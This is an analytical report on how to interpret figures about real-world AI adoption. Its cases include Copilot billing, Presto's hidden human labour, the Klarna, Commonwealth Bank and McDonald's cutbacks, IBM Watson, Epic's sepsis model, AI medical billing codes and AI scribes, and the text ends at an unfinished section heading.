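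GitHub Copilot moved to usage-based billing on 1 June 2026. For the quarter that ended that month, Microsoft reported that Copilot revenue in this business "accelerated over 60% quarter-over-quarter". Some of that probably came from charging for existing use that the flat fee had not reflected, so revenue before and after the switch is not directly comparable, as with the Census series before and after its question changed. Growth since then is more informative, and by October customers' consumption of credits (the units in which Microsoft bills for use) on GitHub's agentic features had more than doubled.

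Hood expects customers to move to usage-based billing more slowly outside coding. The number of Copilot customers consuming credits rose by over 75 percent in the quarter to September, but this doesn't show how many credits they used. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reports that usage-based billing would be on by default from 1 December for Copilot Business, the version for small and medium-sized firms, with an adjustable limit of 4,000 credits per user per month. Some firms could then start consuming paid credits without deciding to, which may make the next customer figure harder to interpret.

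The shift can also make seat counts understate AI use. In April, Hood attributed weaker renewals of Dynamics 365, Microsoft's business software, partly to customers dividing their spending between seats and consumption. If agents take over some of the work, a company may need fewer seats while using more AI.

### Hidden human labour

A product can be in daily use and still be less automated than its vendor claims. In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled charges that Presto Automation had made false and misleading statements about Presto Voice, a system that takes drive-through orders at fast-food restaurants (SEC, 2025).

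Presto claimed that its system eliminated human order taking, but the SEC found that the system "relied heavily" on workers abroad to complete orders, according to Ropes & Gray's *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration* (2025). Cooley PubCo's *SEC charges AI washing* (2025) quotes the SEC's order as finding that the first version built on Presto's own speech technology needed a human agent "in all instances".

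Presto also published the rate at which the system completed orders "without restaurant staff intervention". An order that a worker abroad had typed in could count towards that rate, because the worker wasn't restaurant staff. The SEC found that the published rate made the system seem to need less human input than it did.

In August 2023 Presto claimed that Presto Voice handled more than 95 percent of orders without human intervention, according to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus*. The company's filings that November showed that humans helped with 70 percent of orders, which leaves at most 30 percent for the AI alone.

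The 70 percent may overstate how often the AI needed help. In Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*, Presto's new chief executive argued that agents stepped in too often and kept the system from learning. Presto began testing a version without agents and warned restaurants that it would probably perform worse at first.

Perera (2025) reported in *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product* that the settlement involved no monetary penalty. By then, Presto had sold its assets to a group of investors. The business kept its customers and product under a new name, according to Mira (2025) in *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix*.

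Hidden labour affects a forecast's estimate of work saved more than its count of sites. If one remote worker can cover three restaurants, the system replaces two of every three order-takers. A forecaster who assumed full automation would overestimate the labour saved by half, and would also overestimate what the AI could do unaided. One case can't show how common hidden labour is, so it doesn't justify a standard deduction for every automated product.

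### Questions to ask about a vendor figure

- Does it count organisations, licences, people or tasks, and how little does it take to be counted?
- What is the total that it should be divided by? For Copilot, 15 million looked very different next to 450 million.
- If it's a growth rate, what was the starting level?
- Does it cover one quarter or everything since launch?
- How many of the seats or users are free, discounted, part of a bundle or on by default?
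- What share of the people with access used the product last week, and how often?
- Do people do part of the work, including contractors and staff in other countries?
- Which figure did the vendor publish last time and leave out this time?

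## Company AI deployments that were cut back, and what happened next

Vendors have little reason to publicise customers who cut back, so these cases mostly become known through the press. Three of the best known involve the payments company Klarna, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia and McDonald's. Only McDonald's switched its system off, though news reports presented all three as backing away from AI. Klarna and the bank changed their staffing plans and, as far as public reports show, kept the AI running.

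| | Klarna | Commonwealth Bank | McDonald's and IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company claimed | Its chatbot does the work of 700 agents (February 2024) | A voice bot makes 45 jobs unnecessary (July 2025) | It is testing automated order-taking (from 2021) |
| What was in use | A chatbot handling two-thirds of service chats | A bot that sorts incoming calls | A voice system in over 100 US restaurants |
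| What it withdrew | A policy of not hiring service staff (May 2025) | The 45 job cuts (August 2025) | The whole system (July 2024) |
| What was running afterwards | The chatbot, with work equal to 853 agents by Klarna's count (November 2025) | Apparently the bot; the bank made over 1,000 other job cuts in 2026 | A different system, in five restaurants (June 2026) |

### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, announced on 27 February 2024 that its new chatbot was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna's AI chatbot* dates the announcement to one month after the chatbot's launch. According to OpenAI, whose technology runs the chatbot, Klarna also said that it had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's service chats, and that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents. Klarna said customers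 now resolved their problems in under 2 minutes, down from 11, and that it expected the chatbot to improve profit by $40 million that year.

The figure of 700 agents was converted from a number of chats, and it's hard to reproduce. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million chats would take about 420,000 hours, or roughly 2,600 full-time agents handling one chat at a time. For 700 agents to be enough, each would have to handle nearly four chats at once, or customers would have to spend much of the 11 minutes waiting. Either is plausible, but an outsider can't tell which is true.

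Klarna cited the chatbot as part of a broader claim that it needed fewer people. According to Fortune's *Klarna stopped all hiring a year ago to replace workers with AI* (2024), chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said in December 2024 that the company had stopped hiring a year earlier and that headcount had fallen 22 percent to 3,500, mostly through attrition. Klarna had a reason to look efficient, because it had filed draft papers for a stock market listing that November.

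In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given cost too much weight and that the result was "lower quality". *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service* (Fisher, 2025) reported that the company would recruit human agents again, for flexible remote work that Siemiatkowski compared to Uber. Fisher noted that the remark about quality was hard to reconcile with the earlier claim about satisfaction. But Klarna had never stopped offering human agents. They worked for outside contractors, so the new recruits were at least partly replacing contractors rather than the chatbot.

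Within about a week, Siemiatkowski was telling interviewers that the headlines were wrong. According to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*, he said the chatbot handled 1.3 million "errands" a month, which had previously taken about 800 people. CXM's *AI-Powered Bank Klarna Shows off the Power of Intelligence* (2025) reported from an earnings call that by November the chatbot was doing the work of 853 people, with savings of around $60 million. It is fair to say that Klarna reversed its staffing policy, but by the company's own count the AI's workload rose 22 percent in 21 months.

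The chatbot's workload probably rose because Klarna grew. Klarna (2026) reported that its active consumers grew by 28 percent in 2025 alone, and the chatbot's share of chats in May 2025 was still two-thirds, the same as in its first month. An accurate forecast of that share would have shown a very fast rise to two-thirds, followed by more than a year with little change. The chatbot probably does less than two-thirds of the work, since Klarna leaves the complex questions to people.

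Several things still rest on the company's word:

- **The unit.** In 2024, 700 agents corresponded to 2.3 million conversations, or about 3,300 each. In 2025, 800 agents corresponded to 1.3 million errands, or about 1,600 each. If an errand takes two conversations on average, the figures agree. If the two words mean the same thing, the volume fell by 43 percent while the number of agents it supposedly replaced went up.
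- **The savings.** If the $60 million is the total since launch, it comes to about $33 million a year, less than Klarna had forecast for 2024. If it is an annual figure, it is half as much again as the forecast.
- **The people replaced.** Klarna's headcount fell 49 percent between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, but contractors' staff aren't part of that headcount. The fall also began before the chatbot existed, so it can't confirm the 700 or the 853.

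The 853 figure is a little more credible than the 700 was, because statements on a listed company's earnings call carry some legal risk. The February 2026 results contained no newer figure. In November 2026, Klarna announced an "AI-assistant" that shops and books restaurants for consumers (*From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026). This is a different product from the customer service assistant, so any user numbers for it will not update the customer service figures.

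Klarna is also an unusual company to generalise from. March (2025), in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, quotes Siemiatkowski admitting that Klarna's phone menus and help pages had not been especially good before the chatbot. A company whose customers already solved easy problems on its website would have fewer easy chats to automate, so applying Klarna's two-thirds figure to it would overstate the effect even if Klarna's published numbers were all accurate.

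### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In late July 2025, Commonwealth Bank put 45 customer service jobs under review after installing a voice bot to sort incoming calls, according to Digital Nation's *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*. The planned cut was about 2 percent of the bank's contact-centre staff, which Information Age put at about 2,400.

The bank and the Finance Sector Union disagreed about whether the bot had reduced calls. The union reported at the time that the bank said the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week. The union said that staff were seeing more calls, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer calls. Both accounts could be true if the bot diverted some calls but the number of customers calling rose by more.

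The bank's plan to cut 45 jobs looks doubtful even if its figure of 2,000 calls a week, which the union disputed, was right. At ten minutes each, 2,000 calls take 333 hours, or about nine full-time jobs. The average call would have to take around 50 minutes to fill 45 jobs.

In August the bank reversed the decision and apologised. It conceded that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". Staff could stay, move elsewhere in the bank or take redundancy, so some of the 45 may have left anyway. Digital Nation did not report that the bank had withdrawn the bot. The bank admitted misjudging how many people it would need, which is a separate forecast from whether the technology would stay in use.

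A year later the bank was cutting far more jobs. It cut about 300 early in 2026 and about 120 in April, then announced 176 technology and engineering cuts in July. In September the union revealed another 172, bringing the union's count for the year to more than 1,000, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026). The bank replied that more than 500 of those affected had moved into other roles there.

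The bank has attributed hardly any of these cuts to automation, so they are weak evidence that the voice bot was just a year early and AI job losses have now arrived. *Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push* (Henderson, 2026) gives the only specific number, which is that automation directly affected six positions in the April round. That is 5 percent of the round and about 0.6 percent of the year's total.

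Six is a minimum rather than an estimate. For the September cuts, the bank cited "structural and operational" changes and evolving technology, which could equally describe a team that needs fewer engineers because AI now writes much of the code or work that is moving abroad. The union accused the bank of readvertising similar roles in India after the July cuts. The bank denied this, as iTnews' *CBA to cut 176 technology and engineering roles* also reported. In November, parliament called in the heads of Australia's four largest banks. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) quotes a union estimate that more than 10,000 banking jobs were lost in two years, many of them to offshoring or AI. The estimate does not separate the two.

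Neither the job cuts nor their reversal is therefore much use for measuring how much the bank uses AI. A better sign is a July 2026 iTnews headline that the bank would extend an AI "orchestration agent" beyond its retail arm. This suggests wider use, but it is an announced plan and, as with any other, someone needs to check whether it was carried out.

### McDonald's and IBM

McDonald's began testing automated order-taking at drive-throughs with IBM in 2021. Morris (2024) reported in *McDonald's just fired its drive-thru AI and is turning to humans instead* that the system was in over 100 restaurants by June 2024. McDonald's has about 13,600 restaurants in the US, so people were still taking the orders at more than 99 percent of them. The company called the project a test throughout and made no commitment to extend it.

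Customers filmed the system making mistakes. ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM* describes one video in which the system kept adding chicken nuggets to an order while the customers asked it to stop. Unnamed sources told CNBC that it also had trouble with accents. McDonald's would not comment on accuracy, and IBM said the technology was fast and accurate. McDonald's told franchisees that the system would be off by 26 July 2024.

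In the same announcement, McDonald's said that voice ordering would be part of its restaurants' future and that it would choose a new system by the end of the year. It did not reveal another test until June 2026, when it said five US restaurants were using Archy, an order-taker built with Google, according to ABC News' *McDonald's testing new AI ordering technology at some drive-thrus* (2026). A broader US rollout should follow in 2027, according to Tech Times UK's *McDonald's Gives AI Another Shot* (2026). A prediction in 2021 that McDonald's would soon automate its drive-throughs will therefore have been at least six years too early, though it was also wrong to conclude in 2024 that the company had given up.

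Two early figures for Archy are both 90 percent, but they measure different things. A franchise owner wrote that it had completed 90 percent of orders without a human stepping in. In September, Durbin (2026), in *McDonald's bets $8.5 billion on a sweeping restaurant makeover*, gave 90 percent as its accuracy rate. The system can finish an order alone and still get it wrong, and staff can take over an order that it had right. A 2025 study by Intouch Insight found that AI drive-throughs got 83 percent of orders right, compared with 87 percent for the industry. Tech Times UK warns that McDonald's figure isn't comparable with those.

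According to The Washington Times (2026), the X account @McFranchisee also claimed that Archy had handled more than a million transactions, but McDonald's has not confirmed this. Split across five restaurants, a million transactions would take about 200 days at 1,000 drive-through orders per restaurant per day, so either the test started around November 2025 or the total includes orders from somewhere else.

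McDonald's chief financial officer, Ian Borden, said that Archy could eventually save at least 50 hours of labour a week in a typical restaurant. That is about 40 percent of the 126 hours a week needed to staff one order-taking post at a drive-through open 18 hours a day. Across all 13,600 US restaurants, the saving would equal 17,000 full-time jobs. Borden added that McDonald's doesn't intend to reduce staffing and would rather have people breading chicken or looking after customers. The Commonwealth Bank case suggests that forecasters should predict hours saved and jobs lost separately.

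### How often companies abandon AI projects

Three cases can't show how often companies cut back on AI. The most cited figure comes from a 2025 survey of more than 1,000 respondents in North America and Europe by 451 Research, a technology research group within S&P Global Market Intelligence. The survey found that 42 percent of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives before production, up from 17 percent a year earlier. Respondents reported that their organisations scrapped an average of 46 percent of projects between proof of concept and broad adoption.

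The 42 percent is the share of companies that dropped more than half of their AI projects, not the share of projects that failed. The average abandonment rate of 46 percent is close to that one-half threshold, so a moderate change in how often companies drop projects can push many of them across it. Suppose that companies' abandonment rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. An average of 46 percent then puts 42 percent of companies above one half, which matches the survey. The 17 percent from the year before implies an average of about 31 percent. On that assumption, the average abandonment rate rose by about half, while the share of companies that dropped most of their projects rose to about two and a half times its earlier level.

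The survey covers projects that never reached production, so it is a reasonable starting point for a pilot such as McDonald's test with IBM. It doesn't apply to Klarna's chatbot, which was already handling most chats when the bad press began. If a company announces that a tool is in routine use, subtracting 46 percent would correct for a risk that has already passed. A forecaster would instead need the share of production systems still running after a year or two, which the survey doesn't measure.

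The 46 percent figure for pilot-stage projects is in line with Gartner's later count of 50 percent or more for generative AI. Hale's November 2026 figure includes any firm that had abandoned at least one AI project, so it isn't a repeat of the 451 Research survey.

All these figures depend on what respondents count as a project. A company that counts every idea someone tried for a week will report a higher abandonment rate than one that counts only funded projects. Some of the rise from 17 to 42 percent may reflect how easy it had become to start a project.

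### Why news of retreats is a biased sample

Reporters are more likely to cover AI deployments that are cut back than those that continue, which can make cutbacks look much more common than they are. Suppose companies announce 1,000 deployments and later cut back 100 of them. If journalists write about half of the cutbacks but only 5 percent of the deployments that continue, the news will cover 50 deployments that were cut back and 45 that continued. Cutbacks will make up about 53 percent of the deployments covered, compared with 10 percent of those announced.

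In this example journalists are ten times as likely to cover a retreat, so the odds of retreat in the news are ten times the true odds. Dividing by that ratio would give the true odds, but in practice the ratio is unknown, and it surely differs between a global restaurant chain and a regional insurer.

News coverage also favours AI uses that face the public or threaten identifiable jobs, and these may well fail at a different rate from the rest. A union publicised the Commonwealth Bank case, which concerned 45 jobs at a company with about 49,000 employees. Customers publicised the McDonald's case with phone videos. Software that matches invoices in a back office has no customers to film it and may have no union watching it.

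There is also a bias in the other direction, because few companies announce that a pilot has lapsed. Many of the abandoned projects in the 451 Research survey probably ended without an announcement. News coverage can therefore exaggerate how often prominent deployments collapse while missing most of the ordinary failures.

Repeated retelling makes the sample of reported cutbacks less accurate. In its 2025 report on Commonwealth Bank, Information Age listed Klarna among companies that had rehired workers they had laid off in favour of AI. But Klarna's human agents had mostly worked for contractors, and the company was recruiting new people for a different kind of job. A forecaster who counts articles will count Klarna many times, often in a version less accurate than the first report. Counting each company once and looking up its latest figure avoids most of these errors.

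### How cancelled projects can accompany rising use

The number of AI projects that reach production is the number started multiplied by the share that survive. If abandonment rises from 31 to 46 percent, survival falls from 69 to 54 percent, and companies need to start only 28 percent more projects for the same number to reach production. If they start more than that, total use grows faster than before, despite the higher failure rate. McKinsey's adoption rate kept rising around the time that abandonment apparently jumped.

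Companies also cancel one supplier's product to buy another's. McDonald's signed a partnership with Google in December 2023, six months before it ended the IBM test. A count of cancelled projects would include the IBM test, even though McDonald's was still interested in automated ordering.

Other companies may expand while one cuts back. Taco Bell embraced AI order-taking just over a month after McDonald's pulled out, and its parent company, Yum Brands, was also testing it at five KFC restaurants in Australia, according to Fortune (2024). White Castle aimed to have voice ordering in more than 100 restaurants by the end of 2024, about as many as McDonald's switched off. *Nvidia and Yum Brands team up to expand AI ordering* (Axios, March 2025) reported a further expansion.

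None of this made automated drive-throughs common. Taco Bell had to rethink its approach after a customer ordered 18,000 waters. In *McDonald's gives drive-thru voice AI another shot*, Restaurant Business argued in June 2026 that the technology still wasn't ready for mass use, because otherwise many more big chains would have it. An industry forecast made in mid-2024 should have allowed for slow growth from a low level, even though the McDonald's news alone suggested a decline and its competitors' announcements suggested a boom.

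## Healthcare AI that was withdrawn and healthcare AI that spread

Outsiders could check little of what Klarna or McDonald's reported about their AI, but healthcare leaves better records because auditors, insurers and medical researchers have reasons to examine what hospitals buy. In those records, spending, installation and use are often only weakly related. IBM's cancer adviser cost one hospital over $62 million and never went into clinical use. A sepsis alarm was already running in hundreds of hospitals when researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Tools that draft doctors' notes had reached almost three-quarters of US hospitals by 2025, faster than the hospitals had planned, but doctors in one trial used them in only about a third of visits.

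### IBM Watson at MD Anderson

In October 2013, IBM and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston presented the Oncology Expert Advisor, a program designed to read patients' records and the medical literature and recommend cancer treatments to doctors. It ran on Watson, the IBM system that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. According to The Texas Tribune, a doctor demonstrated the program on leukaemia cases at the launch and stressed that clinicians would still make the final decision.

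Publicity about the project made it look further along than it was. According to a photo caption in Texas Medical Center's *IBM Watson Joins MD Anderson in Cancer Fight*, the same doctor "uses IBM's Watson cognitive system while consulting with patients and colleagues", but the article itself describes the system as still in training. A reader who saw only the caption would have thought the system was in routine use, when the project was at most a pilot.

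The University of Texas System, which includes MD Anderson, published an audit of the project in January 2017. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017) puts the total spent at $62.1 million. Almost $40 million went to IBM and over $21 million to PwC, according to CIO, a trade magazine. IBM's contract dated from June 2012, 16 months before the launch event, and the parties extended it 12 times. As of September 2016, the system was not in clinical use and nobody had piloted it outside MD Anderson, although one of its main purposes was to bring the centre's expertise to ordinary hospitals, where most cancer patients are treated.

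One problem was that MD Anderson switched to Epic's electronic records system in 2016 and nobody updated Watson to read it. The project's target had also moved, from one disease to five further types of leukaemia and later to lung cancer. The university's chancellor told the auditors that goals had shifted so often, and the paperwork was so incomplete, that no one could determine whether the contractors had met the revised milestones. Fierce Biotech quotes the audit's finding that fees were "consistently set just below the amount that would have required Board approval", so the project also avoided a review in which the Board might have asked for results.

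The auditors looked only at contracting and procurement. They wrote that their report gave no opinion on the science or the system's capabilities, which an outside consultant was reviewing separately. So the audit is good evidence about Watson's use but poor evidence about the quality of its advice. IBM defended the project as a success that "likely could have been deployed" if MD Anderson had wanted to continue. But according to the audit, IBM had agreed that the system was "not ready for human investigational or clinical use". Both statements can be true only if IBM meant that the system could have been deployed after more work.

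MD Anderson didn't give up on the idea straight away. Fierce Biotech reported that the hospital was seeking bids from new partners, much as McDonald's looked for another supplier after IBM. Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York was also still using Watson's cancer tool, which CIO described as "doing just fine" there. A forecaster in early 2017 could not have inferred from one hospital's experience that Watson had no future in medicine.

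Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reports that IBM's health division had 7,000 staff and that IBM saw healthcare as a $200 billion market. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell the division's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. The staff count, like the $62 million, measured how much effort went into the product, not how many doctors used it.

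### Epic's sepsis model

Epic is the largest seller of electronic records systems to US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that kills many hospital patients and needs prompt treatment. Hundreds of hospitals installed the model.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published the best-known outside test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They used the scores the model had calculated every 15 minutes during 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, and counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. To test whether the model gave useful warning, they excluded scores calculated after a clinician had intervened.

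Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 percent. The model caught 843 of these cases, a sensitivity of 33 percent, and missed 1,709. It produced alerts in 6,971 stays, 18 percent of the total. Only 12 percent of the stays with alerts involved sepsis (843 of 6,971), so doctors would have to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors were already acting in many of the 843 cases. The model found only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

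The Michigan team measured the model's area under the curve (AUC) at 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study.

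The disagreement was mostly about definitions. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researcher Karandeep Singh explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. He didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he objected that clinicians miss some cases and that a model trained this way learns to predict the ones they recognise. The model's first version also used antibiotics as a predictor, which can improve a model's score, but a warning that comes after a doctor has ordered them is too late to help.

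Results outside Michigan's hospital system varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital therefore could not have predicted from Epic's or Michigan's figures how well the model would work on its own patients.

The number of installations is also easy to overstate. The 56 percent of US hospitals and health systems mentioned in the University of Michigan's news release is the share that used any Epic software. All of them could have had the sepsis model, but only some did.

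Epic released a second version in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it is adjusted to each hospital's own past patients and uses a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. Some of the same researchers then tested it at four health systems. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 over 227,091 hospital visits, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. With the alert level set to catch 60 percent of cases, doctors would have to evaluate four to eight patients for each case found, compared with seven to 14 for the old version.

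That is a clear improvement, but the 60 percent sensitivity excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model gives no usable score that early. These patients made up 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Counting them as misses lowers the sensitivity to between 42 and 54 percent. The study also measured prediction rather than survival, so it doesn't show that the alerts helped patients.

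According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version of its sepsis algorithm by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. The old version had done badly in outside tests, and the Michigan study was already four years old. Some installations of the old version may have had little effect on care. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reported that the first version sent so many alerts that doctors tuned them out or hospitals turned them off.

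Hospitals had reasons to install a sepsis alarm regardless of how well it worked. Medical guidelines strongly recommend screening for sepsis, and federal agencies judge hospitals on their sepsis rates. Wong and colleagues add that health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients.

### What insurance claims show

Mammography software went through something similar a generation earlier. Early studies of programs that mark suspicious areas on breast X-rays found up to 20 percent better detection, but later research found no tangible benefit to women. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a reason to measure what happens after a device is approved. By then, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 500 AI devices, and their makers rarely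 disclosed where they were in use.

American doctors bill insurers with standard codes, and some codes exist only for procedures that use AI. Wu and colleagues identified 16 such procedures and searched for them among 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023. They found 91,510 claims for these procedures, or about one in every 120,000.

| Procedure | Example product | Code in use since | Claims | Share |
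|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood flow in the heart's arteries | HeartFlow | 2018 | 67,306 | 73.5% |
| Diabetic eye disease | LumineticsCore | 2021 | 15,097 | 16.5% |
| Plaque in the heart's arteries | Cleerly | 2021 | 4,459 | 4.9% |
| Liver scans | LiverMultiScan | 2021 | 2,428 | 2.7% |
| The other 12 procedures | | 2022 or 2023 | 2,220 | 2.4% |

Two procedures accounted for 90 percent of the claims. Two others had none, and three had one each. Counting FDA authorisations as a sign of spread would have badly misled a forecaster, because most of the activity came from a few products.

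The claims undercount AI use, though. The database covers about 40 percent of US claims and mostly people under 65 with private insurance, so it underrepresents older people, who are more likely to have heart disease. Radiology has many of the authorised devices, but radiologists usually bill for AI under the same codes as ordinary scans, so most of their use is missing. Software that a hospital buys for its own use, such as a sepsis alarm, doesn't appear either. Even if the true number were ten times as high, AI would account for only one claim in 12,000.

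Half of the procedures had codes that were about a year old or less, and use of most of the procedures was growing exponentially, so low counts in 2023 also didn't mean that doctors had rejected these devices. HeartFlow's code was three years older than any other, which must explain some of its lead.

Payment probably explains more of it. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, paid $930 for a HeartFlow analysis in a doctor's office. Several of the newer procedures had no national rate, so their makers had to negotiate with each insurer. But a high price alone isn't enough. Private insurers paid a median of $693 for Cleerly's analysis, while Medicare paid $45 for the eye test, yet the eye test had more than three times as many claims.

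Serif Health, a company that works with healthcare price data, tracked 21 groups of AI procedures with 48 billing codes in March 2026, up from 16 procedures and 32 codes in the earlier study. The increase is approximate because the selection rules differ somewhat, and the count does not cover how often doctors bill the codes. The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices by July 2025, more than twice as many as in 2023, while the number of procedures with their own codes rose by only about a third. The gap between authorised and separately billable AI has therefore widened, but some of the new devices may be in heavy use under ordinary codes.

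### AI that drafts clinical notes

Ambient documentation tools, or AI scribes, record the conversation between doctor and patient and draft the note the doctor would otherwise write. They have spread much faster than the billable devices.

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyses a survey of 2,203 hospitals conducted from April to October 2025. Seventy-three percent used AI to draft notes, the most common of 16 uses, and 77 percent used generative AI of some kind. A year earlier, 32 percent were using generative AI and another 25 percent planned to adopt it within a year, which implied a total of 57 percent. Use grew by 45 percentage points, about 180 percent of the planned growth. This overshoot is larger than any in the Census record of firms' plans, and discounting the hospitals' plans would have moved a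 forecast in the wrong direction.

Changes in the survey may explain some of the jump. Richwine and colleagues report that 57 percent of hospitals had predictive AI built into their records system in 2025, but they cite a figure of 71 percent for 2024. It's unlikely that so many hospitals removed it within a year, and a change in the questions or in who responded could have affected the generative AI figures too. Still, only a very large error would bring the generative figure of 77 percent down to the planned 57 percent.

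A hospital counts as an adopter even if only a few of its doctors use the tool. Trials show what happens once doctors have it. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, that randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two products or to neither. A larger, non-randomised study compared over 1,800 users at five US hospitals with 6,770 colleagues, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*. A randomised trial at the University of Wisconsin found less burnout, according to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, and less time spent on notes, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

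| Study | How much doctors used the tool | Change in time spent on notes |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA, Nabla | 29.5% of visits | 9.5% less than doctors without a tool |
| UCLA, Microsoft's DAX Copilot | 33.5% of visits | No significant change (1.7% less) |
| Five hospitals | 32% of users had it on in more than half of visits | 16 minutes a day less, or 10% |
| Wisconsin | Not in the summary | 0.36 hours a day less, or about 22 minutes |

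The average savings are modest, partly because doctors left the tools off for most visits. If Nabla's whole effect came from the visits in which doctors used it, it cut the time for those notes by about 32 percent. In the five-hospital study, clinicians who used a scribe in more than half of their visits saved three times as much documentation time. But people for whom a tool works well have more reason to use it, so this doesn't show that other doctors would benefit from using it more.

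The UCLA result also shows why a comparison group matters. The trade magazine 24x7 reported that Nabla users got 41 seconds faster per note, while doctors without a tool got 18 seconds faster over the same two months, so only about 23 seconds of the improvement was due to Nabla. A vendor that published only before-and-after figures could have claimed all 41. The evidence that Nabla is better than DAX is weaker, because the published comparisons are between each tool and no tool, and the two margins of error overlap by about half.

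If every doctor at the 73 percent of hospitals with these tools had a scribe and used it in 30 percent of visits, as at UCLA, AI would draft notes for about 22 percent of all visits. The real figure in 2025 was probably lower, since many hospitals had presumably given the tools to only some of their doctors. It may have risen since, because two months is a short time to change a habit. The share of doctors who still use a scribe a year after getting one would better indicate how long the deployments will last.

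The financial return looks small so far. Users in the five-hospital study saw an average of half a patient more per week, which brought in $167 a month per clinician. If a licence costs more than that, the hospital needs another reason to pay for it. Lower staff turnover and fewer costly errors are possible reasons, according to a commentary quoted in The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*. Doctors also seem to like the tools more than the minutes saved would explain. Both UCLA groups reported less stress, even though the DAX users' notes took about as long as before. These were secondary results that a larger trial would have to confirm.

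### Health care in the Census survey

Health care's reported use of AI was already above the national average before autumn 2026. In Kent Applied's table of BTOS results, the sector was ahead in all 26 surveys from November 2025 to the start of November 2026, but its lead has been shrinking. Averaged over six surveys, the lead fell from 2.9 percentage points at the start of that period to 1.8 points by early October. In the two surveys since the Census Bureau changed its wording to "Super Intelligence", the lead has been 0.4 and 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero given the sampling error for a single sector.

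The rate of AI use in health care seems to have last crossed the national rate a year earlier, around the time of a different wording change. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in the Health Care Sector*, a research letter, used the old question about producing goods or services. Its figures, as reported in Open Minds' *Ctrl + Staff*, show use in health care rising from 5.9 percent in September 2023 to 8.3 percent in May 2025. The national rate rose from 3.8 percent to around 9 percent over roughly the same period, so health care went from ahead to slightly behind. When the Census Bureau began asking about "any business function" in November 2025, health care was ahead again, at 18.1 percent against 17.3 percent nationally.

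The broader question may be particularly good at capturing AI use in medical practices. A clinic that uses AI to draft notes might not have thought of this as producing its service, but would probably count it as a business function. Note-drafting tools were also spreading quickly in 2025, so the new wording can't explain all of the increase in reported use.

Health care was close to the national average in the old figures, so it can't have lagged behind every other part of the economy, as Open Minds concluded. The four sectors Open Minds lists for comparison, including finance and information, are among the heaviest users of AI. Retail's rate was only about 14 percent in spring 2026, according to the Census Bureau, when health care's was above 20 percent.

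The sector's rate peaked at 27.6 percent in early October, which is also far below the 81 percent of hospitals that used some kind of AI in 2025. The BTOS counts every business equally, and most businesses in this sector are small, such as doctors' offices, care homes and, because the category includes social assistance, child care centres. Nursing and residential care homes used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care.

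EconoTimes' *U.S. Health Care Workers Report Lower Workplace AI Use Than Peers* (2026) describes a March 2026 Census household survey in which health care workers used AI at work less than people in other occupations did. The difference was largest for generating ideas. Health care is still above average in the share of businesses that use AI, but a forecast of the hours AI will save in hospitals should start from the share of workers who use it.

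### What separated the tools that spread

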